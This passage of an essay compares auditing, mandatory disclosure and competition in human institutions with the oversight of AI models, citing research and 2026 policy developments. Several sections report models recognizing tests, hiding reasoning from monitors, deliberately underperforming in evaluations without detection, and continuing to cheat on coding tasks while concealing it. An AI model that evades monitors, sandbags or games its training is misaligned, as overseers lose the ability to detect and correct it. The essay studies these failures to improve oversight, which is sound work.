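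The inspections seem to have improved audits. Some governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 paper he found that auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Audits still have many problems. In 2023 inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits examined, although inspectors tend to pick risky audits.

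The board has had trouble keeping its inspection samples secret. KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. Knowing the sample in advance let KPMG staff go back over the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The board also depends on politicians' support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, but the SEC replaced the board's chair and cut the board's budget for 2026.

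### How much fraud nobody finds

Andersen's collapse gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. About a fifth of large American public companies had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and the new auditors all had reason to examine them closely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

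Suppose fraud comes to light at 3% of former Andersen clients but only 1% of other companies. If fraud is equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposes all of it among Andersen's former clients, then only one fraud in three comes to light at the other companies. From the actual data, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

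The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. They showed no more signs of fraud from 1998 to 2000, and no significant difference from 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded. The method also assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely too strong, so the true detection rate is probably lower than a third. On the other hand, most of the cases counted as frauds are allegations that companies settled or accounts they had to correct, and some of the counts are small.

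By this estimate, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That fraud would have cost about $254 billion in 2004, compared with $19.9 billion for complying with Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point. The result partly supports the precedent argument, because shareholders still do well from companies while missing most of the fraud in them. But they can do so only because a typical fraud costs them part of one company's value, and an overseer who missed two-thirds of an AI's serious misconduct could not count on the harm being so limited.

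### A car that recognized its test

Careful and honest auditors can still fail if what they audit behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests. A car under test runs on rollers and follows a standard pattern of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly turns. When the software detected such signs, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

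Researchers working with West Virginia University put measuring equipment in Volkswagen cars, drove them on ordinary roads and reported their findings in 2014. Repeating the official test would have revealed nothing, even with 300 cars picked at random. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

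Gujarat's plants had a cruder version of the same opportunity, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters properly for the day. The unannounced back-checks made this harder, much as testing cars on ordinary roads made it harder for Volkswagen to cheat.

### What an auditor of a model can sample

An AI model that nobody has released yet has no record of real use that an auditor could sample, as she could sample a company's ledger. She can invent situations and see what the model does, but these are limited to what she thought of and are not a random sample of what the model will encounter. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make such results informative about other settings. Running more tests or using an independent auditor does not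 solve this problem.

Records of actual use are a better equivalent of a ledger. The auditor can draw 300 sessions at random after they have ended, when the model can no longer change what it did. If she finds no misconduct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions contain misconduct she would recognize. That is weak assurance for a model with ten million sessions a day, because almost 100,000 of them could still contain such misconduct. The assurance is weaker still if the model is better than she is at the work she is checking, because she may not notice a deliberate flaw in a program it wrote.

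Someone auditing an AI model may also be able to study its training data, versions saved during training, and the activity inside the model. No company auditor can observe a manager's thoughts, so this could become an advantage over auditing in human institutions. The tools for interpreting a model's internal activity are still immature.

The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, said in February 2026 that it had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning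 mentioned that they might be in a test.

A model that recognizes a test may still behave the same way outside it, so a passed test may still be informative. But recognition can make misbehavior harder to catch. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of situations, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then 300 tests are only as useful as 30 tests it doesn't recognize, and the chance of catching it falls from 95% to about 26%. Running 3,000 tests would restore the 95%, provided that recognizing one test doesn't make the model more likely to recognize another. If the tests share a clue, such as the rollers in Volkswagen's case, extra tests may add nothing.

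Developers can respond by building tests from real sessions, or by checking real sessions afterwards. A more capable model needs fewer clues to spot an artificial test, so the first method probably gets harder as the capability gap grows. The second method doesn't depend on fooling the model and catches frequent misconduct well, but it would almost certainly miss a model that behaved properly in a billion sessions while it waited for one good opportunity. Accountants face the same problem with a single enormous fraud, and they deal with it by examining the largest sums most closely. To do the same, an auditor of an AI would need to know in advance which sessions gave the model the most power to do harm.

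### Auditing the developer

Much of the new law concerns the company that builds the model. An auditor checks whether the company keeps its promises, including whether it ran the tests in its own safety plan and whether managers ignored the results. This resembles an accountant's test of internal controls and requires less understanding of the model than auditing the model itself. A developer could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model if its safety plan was poor or the model could easily recognize the tests. Good test results also don't show that the developer kept its promises.

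In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, under a law known as SB 315. The law applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and it requires an audit every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must determine whether the developer is following its own published safety protocols, as the law firm Akerman explained before the governor signed the bill. The law also sets rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access to materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The state can seek up to $3 million for each violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability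 bill* had reported that legislators moved the date to 2028.

California's governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarizes a version of AB 1405 from before its enactment, which prohibited conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct by auditors. A registry lets a state exclude bad auditors, but someone still has to identify them. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment, but it needed back-checks to learn how often auditors were wrong.

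Developers have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security exercise, Anthropic pledged to give independent "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

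Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Andersen's $27 million of non-audit work for Enron is a good reason to agree. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

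The developers and evaluators then argued about what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

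OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's own tests are. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more like a contractor than an auditor.

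Their access is more limited than an accountant would want. Apollo can examine only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), and OpenAI can withhold material for reasons such as security. Even if Apollo's sample is representative, its conclusions will cover only what OpenAI agreed to let it examine. OpenAI did accept that it may not hide findings merely because they are unfavourable.

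Evaluators also need OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with employees it has not approved, and none of them can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These limits prevent evaluators from learning much of what whistleblowers know. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

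The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged them well short of Altman's promise. He also pointed out that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Illinois will require someone to check this, but only once a year and against a plan OpenAI wrote.

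## Mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law requires a company to publish information about itself and leaves investors, lenders and rivals to judge it, whereas an auditor goes into the company and checks its claims. For example, American public companies publish accounts every quarter and must report a change of chief executive within four business days. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a seller would disclose everything even without such a law.

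### Why silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples and can say as little as he likes about their contents, provided he doesn't lie. If his label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer will conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer will conclude that a box with no label is empty.

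The same reasoning works for a group of companies. Suppose ten companies have qualities from 1 to 10, each can prove its own quality for free, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If no company discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, 5.5. The quality-10 company therefore discloses and gets 10. Buyers now know that the silent companies average only 5, so the quality-9 company discloses too. That lowers the average of the rest to 4.5, so the quality-8 company does the same. This continues down to the quality-2 company, which discloses because buyers would otherwise pay it 1.5. The quality-1 company gains nothing by disclosing, but buyers can infer its quality because it is the only one still silent.

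Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman whose customer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is bad news. The result suits the precedent argument because the customer needs suspicion but hardly any expertise. It also suggests that a law against lying is enough.

But unravelling works only if buyers can verify what sellers say, disclosure is cheap and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys the many ways it can fail. For instance, if proving its quality costs a company 2, the process stops halfway. Company 6 gains by disclosing, because it keeps 4, whereas silence would get it 3.5, the average of companies 1 to 6. Company 5 would keep 3 by disclosing, which is also the average of companies 1 to 5, so it may as well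 stay silent.

Buyers' doubt about what sellers know has a similar effect. Suppose there are twenty companies, two at each quality from 1 to 10, and one of each pair doesn't know its own quality. Those ten say nothing because they have nothing to report, so buyers can no longer treat silence as an admission of low quality. Companies that know they are a 1, 2, 3 or 4 can then stay silent too, and buyers will pay about 4.6 for any silent company, which is the average quality of the whole silent group.

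Readers may also fail to infer that silence hides bad news. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that when Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to take part in a hygiene grading scheme, only 58% of inspections led to an online grade. If diners had assumed the worst about every restaurant that stayed silent, far more restaurants would presumably have taken part. The best A-grade restaurants disclosed less often than the weaker A-grade ones, perhaps because they saw no need to advertise their grade.

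Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few facts. If the salesman has a hundred facts about his product and she can absorb five, he will give her the five most favourable. She can work out that the other 95 are no better than the worst of these, but she may not learn much from that.

These failures are the usual argument for making disclosure mandatory, but a mandate can backfire. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that may run fewer studies of side effects if it must publish all of them.

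### Readers who do the work

The nurse with the pension has never read the aircraft maker's annual report, and she doesn't need to, because others do. Analysts read it to advise their clients, and banks read it before they lend. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, read it to look for problems. These readers' trades and advice move the share price, so the price the nurse's fund pays already reflects much of what they have found.

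People who followed Enron varied widely in how well they read its disclosures. The short seller James Chanos began to bet against the company in late 2000, about a year before it collapsed, after studying its public filings. He repeatedly read the footnotes about deals with the finance chief's partnerships but could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. Most Wall Street analysts still recommended the shares in the autumn of 2001. The main credit-rating agencies rated Enron's debt as safe enough for cautious investors until four days before the bankruptcy.

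Analysts and rating agencies have conflicts of interest much like those of auditors. An analyst's employer may also be selling the company's shares, and companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Even honest ratings can mislead if the issuer decides which one to publish. Suppose a bond deserves a 5, and each of two agencies is equally likely to give it a 4 or a 6. Both agencies are right on average, but an issuer that publishes only the higher rating will show investors a 6 three times out of four.

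Complexity makes the problem worse. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which a rating agency's concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if it earns a large share of its income from rating simple assets. That is discouraging for a principal who would rely on outside experts to interpret a highly capable AI.

American companies also have reason not to lie, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, regulators can fine it, and an executive who lies knowingly can go to prison. Enron's former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling served about twelve years for fraud and other crimes.

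### What disclosure laws have achieved

Before 1964, American disclosure law covered companies listed on a stock exchange but not most of those whose shares traded over the counter (directly through dealers). That year Congress extended it to the larger over-the-counter companies. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2006 that shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to listed companies from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. Investors apparently expected managers to serve them better once companies had to report, although some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders.

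In *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) doubt that investors valued the law at all. Companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange before 1964 became subject to the disclosure rules by moving, whereas most that moved later were already subject to them. If investors valued the rules, the earlier moves should have raised share prices more, but the study found no statistically significant difference. It also found that most of the companies in earlier studies had already been giving investors financial information. A legal requirement can still make such information more credible and harder to withdraw, but a gain of more than a tenth looks large for that alone.

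A second disputed success comes from Los Angeles County, which began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the grades probably did not cause the fall in illness, though people had cited it in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting grades elsewhere. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California a few years earlier, and admissions were already falling as it faded. Jin and Leslie's method detected nearly the same "effect" in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

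Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, under the same title, that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of southern California. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to that reply, reports that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect. The critics have the better argument, since the rest of southern California had the same outbreak. But they did not re-examine the findings about scores and customers, and other evidence suggests that diners react to grades when they see them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp, found that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants.

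Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and on ten very sick ones, of whom 20% die. Her overall death rate is 2.9%. If she turns the very sick patients away, it falls to 1%, although she operates no better than before. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the statistics leave out. David Dranove and three colleagues concluded in 2003 that these report cards had led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and had done harm overall.

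The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure usually fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they blame the politics behind disclosure laws, the incentives of those who must disclose and, above all, people's limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure does seem to work.

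Much of this disagreement depends on who reads the disclosures. Someone who clicks through a website's terms would have to understand them herself, and she has little reason to try. A shareholder can rely on professionals who earn money by reading company accounts, and on a share price that reflects some of what they learn. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies more strongly to consumer warnings than to company accounts.

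### An AI's account of itself

An AI can disclose things about itself in its answers to questions and in its stated reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is closer to a manager's working notes than to his annual report. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem may have trouble leaving its real plan out.

The notes can still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. In a later OpenAI study with 13 evaluations, monitors that read the models' reasoning did much better than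 monitors that had only their actions, according to Winsome Marketing. Longer reasoning generally helped.

Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that the score for this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks.

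These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less would also get fewer flags. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

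Some outside experts worried more about Astra's successors. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reported fears that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Unravelling alone is unlikely to produce such a standard. A developer could advertise that its model is readable, but it would gain only if customers were willing to pay for readability, and many may prefer a more capable model.

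A model may also not know the answer to a question about its own conduct. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. An overseer therefore can't treat every gap or wrong answer as an admission. A model with something to hide can pass for one that doesn't know, just as weak companies could hide among those that had nothing to report.

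### What could take the place of liability

An executive who lies to investors can be fined or imprisoned, but an AI has no savings and cannot go to prison. The easiest penalty for its developer to apply is training, which may teach the AI to hide misconduct instead of stopping it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under heavy training of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

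Later that year, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after each answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in about 4% of cases on average. The method is promising, but it needs a judge that can recognize a false confession, and such a judge is hardest to find in the areas where the model is most capable.

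The law can make the developer liable instead. California's frontier AI law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer whose model had deceived it might well qualify for the exemption. A developer that avoided asking its model awkward questions would also have less bad news to report, like a drug company that runs fewer studies.

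Grossman's work on warranties suggests relying less on disclosure. Few drivers can judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they all notice when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee against breakdowns instead of describing how it built the car. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any losses its AI causes. That would work for a botched tax return, but the promise would be worth little if the loss exceeded the developer's assets or if nobody could trace the loss to the AI.

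In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing. An overseer could do the same with an AI's assurances. If it says a program is safe, she can withhold permission until it supplies evidence she can check, such as a test she can run or a proof a separate program can verify. She then doesn't need to know whether the AI is honest. But she would have to do without advice nobody can check in time, such as a strategy whose results take ten years to appear. An AI more capable than she is may have the most to offer in those cases.

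## Competition: leaving, replacing and comparing

Competition can help people oversee an agent whose claims they cannot check. They can leave if it serves them badly, and they can compare its results with those of other agents doing the same job. Both take very little expertise. A household can change its electricity supplier without understanding power stations, and it can see that its bill is higher than the neighbours'.

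### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two things people can do when an organization gets worse. They can leave or buy elsewhere, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. An organization that loses customers learns that something is wrong but not what. People who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes effort and works only if somebody listens. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

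Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman saw Nigeria's state railway keep performing badly even though lorries competed with it, including for peanuts grown some 800 miles from the ports. The customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, switched to lorries first. Losing customers did not force the railway to improve, because public money could cover its losses. A lazy monopoly may even welcome a little competition, because its most troublesome customers leave.

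The nurse with the pension is less able to leave than she seems. If her fund tracks a stock market index, it has to hold the aircraft maker's shares as long as the company stays in the index, so it can only vote or complain. Even a fund that is free to sell needs a buyer, and the sale leaves the same managers in charge.

### Takeovers

Selling can still discipline managers if it lowers the share price enough to attract a buyer for the whole company. Suppose shares trade at $80 under the present managers and would be worth $100 under better ones. A bidder who buys them all at $90 and replaces the managers gains $10 a share, and so do the sellers. Only the bidder has to understand the business, because the sellers can decide by comparing $90 with $80.

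In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out that a small shareholder who expects the takeover bid to succeed should refuse $90 and wait for her share to be worth $100. If everyone reasons like this, nobody sells and the bid fails. Bidders can get around this, for example by quietly buying some shares before they announce the bid, but managers also have defences against takeovers.

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that helped protect those managers from takeovers. These laws typically stopped a large new shareholder from merging with the company for three to five years, so a raider could not use the company's assets to pay for the takeover. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when a takeover becomes less likely. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories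 were, so two factories in the same town could face the same local economy while only one belonged to a newly protected company.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions. They did not use it to expand their companies, as Niskanen's budget-seeking officials would have done. Workers gained from the higher wages, so not all of the shareholders' loss was waste, but the fall in productivity suggests that some of it was.

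Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the damage depended on how much competition the companies faced in their own markets. Return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries, but there was no significant effect in highly competitive ones. A company whose customers can easily leave apparently has little room for slack, even if its shareholders cannot remove the managers.

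Some legal scholars doubt that these laws had much effect. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that boards could already block a hostile bid with a "poison pill", which lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a raider's stake gets too large. If they are right, something other than the laws may explain the results. But the results differed between competitive and uncompetitive industries, which counts somewhat against this objection, since any other cause would have to produce the same pattern.

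### Competing to please the wrong person

People and companies can also leave a government. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that households choose among towns according to their taxes and services, and that towns therefore have to compete for residents. But moving house is expensive, and few families would give up their jobs and friends over one poor public service. An American company can change its legal home much more easily, by reincorporating in another state without moving its offices.

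But managers propose such moves, and they may do so for reasons that don't help shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with strong antitakeover laws were better at keeping their local companies. Competition between states may therefore have helped spread laws that shielded managers from competition for their jobs.

Credit ratings have the same problem. Because the issuer of a bond chooses who rates it, an agency that adopts stricter standards can lose business to a more lenient one. In 2004 an employee of Standard & Poor's told colleagues that the agency had just lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's, which asked for less protection for investors. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as competition from a third agency, Fitch, increased, the two larger agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

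Leaving also costs money, even when a better agent is available. Suppose a rival offers a ministry the same computer service for £10 million a year, but moving the data and retraining the staff would cost £6 million. Over a three-year contract, the present supplier can charge almost £12 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. The extra £2 million a year is an agency rent created by the switching cost, and the supplier could earn it even if the ministry knew everything about the supplier's work.

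### Paying each firm what its rivals spend

Comparison can help a principal who cannot leave at all. A regulator that sets prices for local monopolies has trouble finding out what their costs ought to be. If it simply pays each firm's costs, no firm has a reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each firm according to the costs of identical firms elsewhere. With three firms, the rule works like this:

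| Firm | Its own cost | Average cost of the other two | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 11 | −3 |

If C cuts its cost from 14 to 12, its payment stays at 11 and its loss shrinks from 3 to 1, so it keeps everything it saves. Shleifer showed that each firm would then cut costs by the amount that is best for society. The regulator needs to know only the three firms' total costs, not how any firm achieved its savings.

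If all three firms let their costs rise to 14, each receives 14 and the comparison shows no difference between them. If they really spend the money, this arrangement is unstable, because A could cut its costs back to 10 and keep the difference of 4. False accounts are more dangerous. If A and B merely report costs of 14, the margins become 4, 2 and 0, so every firm does better than under honest reporting. A firm would gain nothing by telling the truth, since its payment depends only on the others' reports. The regulator would pay 42 instead of 36 and would wrongly conclude that the firms were equally efficient.

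Firms are rarely identical, so the regulator has to adjust for differences it can observe. If C pumps water over hills and this adds 3 to its cost, it should receive 14, the others' average of 11 plus 3, and it breaks even. To make this adjustment, the regulator has to know that hills affect cost and by how much, and C has an incentive to exaggerate how steep its hills are.

Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, already used a similar scheme. From 1983 it paid hospitals a fixed amount per patient, based on the diagnosis and national average costs. A hospital that treated a pneumonia patient for less than that amount could keep the difference, but it could also gain by recording a more serious diagnosis. Leemore Dafny found in 2005 that when Medicare changed the prices of certain diagnoses, hospitals responded mainly by classifying more patients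 under the better-paid ones.

### Voters who look at the state next door

Voters can also use neighbouring states as a yardstick. If a governor raises taxes by 5%, they may not know whether he is wasteful or the economy has got worse. A shared cause is more likely if neighbouring states raised theirs by about as much, but if those states left taxes unchanged, voters have more reason to suspect waste. The comparison removes the effect of luck the states share, much as a board can subtract the effect of the oil price from an oil company's profit.

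In *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested this idea with data on American states from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had also raised taxes. Governors also tended to follow neighbouring states' tax changes, unless a term limit prevented them from running again.

Governors might copy their neighbours for other reasons, such as fear that businesses will move across the border. A governor in his last term would presumably still worry about that, so the difference between the two groups supports the yardstick explanation. This is encouraging for the precedent, because it suggests that voters who know little about public finance can still influence tax policy. But voters who compare their state with its neighbours cannot tell whether all of the states are taxing too much.

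### English water companies

England has used yardstick comparison on a large scale for more than three decades. Each water company is a monopoly in its region, so a household can change supplier only by moving house. Since the government privatized the industry in 1989, the regulator Ofwat has set limits on prices, normally for five years at a time. It relies mainly on statistical comparisons between companies for everyday running and maintenance costs, and expects weaker companies to match the costs of the best quarter of companies.

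The comparison depends on having enough companies, and there are fewer than twenty large ones. English law therefore has special rules for water mergers, under which the competition authority considers how much losing one company would harm Ofwat's ability to compare the rest. Ofwat also depends on data from the companies. In 2019 it announced a £126 million package of penalties and customer rebates against Southern Water, which had deliberately misreported the performance of its sewage works.

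By then the public had become angry about sewage in rivers, and several companies had large debts. The government set up a commission under Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) concluded that the differences between companies fundamentally limit how precise benchmarking can be. It recommended keeping the comparisons but adding supervisors who know each company well.

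Companies and investors told the Independent Water Commission that the yardstick could trap a weak company in a "doom loop", in which Ofwat gives it less money because better companies manage with less, and it then cannot afford the repairs that would improve its performance. Companies have an interest in saying this, and Ofwat cannot easily tell a badly run company from one with difficult pipes. Ofwat has made more exceptions over time, with special claims rising from less than 1% of everyday spending in the 2019 review to about 6.5% in the 2024 review. To judge each exception, Ofwat needs some of the detailed knowledge that the yardstick was supposed to make unnecessary.

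Ofwat also rewarded companies whose plans came close to its view of their costs. Thames Water, which had £16.8 billion of debt and the worst assets by Ofwat's measures, asked for more money for maintenance. Ofwat called its plan inadequate and its evidence insufficient, and imposed a £141 million penalty. Penalties like this give other companies a reason to keep quiet about the state of their pipes, even if Ofwat was right about the evidence.

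A mistake that every company makes is the hardest to detect by comparing them. If every company needs to spend 12 on maintenance but spends only 9, then 9 looks normal, and Ofwat may set the next allowance at 9. Some of those who gave evidence to the Independent Water Commission thought something like this had happened. Ofwat replied that in the 2019 review it had rejected no schemes on the grounds that customers could not afford them. The only full valuation of the industry's assets since privatization took place in 2008. It implied much higher costs for wear and tear, but Ofwat was not satisfied with the evidence and did not raise allowances across the board.

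The government largely accepted the criticism. In its White Paper of January 2026, it said that the existing model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Defra (2026), the environment department, promised a single new regulator and a water bill during the current Parliament. The bill had not reached Parliament by 4 November, when the EFRA Committee, the MPs who scrutinize the department, published *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026). The committee worried that supervisors who work closely with a company might start to take its side. Its full report, *Reforming the water sector* (2026), also called for better checks on the companies' data.

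Other plans give customers more say, since they still cannot leave. Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds* announced eight regional councils that will help set investment priorities. CCW, which represents water customers, said on 27 November that it would become a watchdog with stronger powers. The bill would also remove limits of between 1% and 3% on the government's shareholding in the main companies, according to Defra's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed*. The state could then become an owner of one of these companies.

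### Whether people could still leave an AI

Someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another within minutes. Switching protects her from the first one's bad advice but doesn't change what it does to other people. A shareholder who sells her shares no longer has a stake in the company's mistakes, but someone who cancels an AI subscription can still be affected by what the AI does. If the AI can damage a power grid, she remains at risk until somebody switches it off or replaces it everywhere.

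A government could order an agency to stop using an AI system, but the agency would then have to manage without it the next morning. The British Post Office was still running its Horizon accounting software in branches in 2025, six years after a judge had accepted the postmasters' case against the software and even though its faults were well known. A tax office or hospital that relied on a highly capable AI for most of its decisions would find it harder to stop than an organization replacing accounting software.

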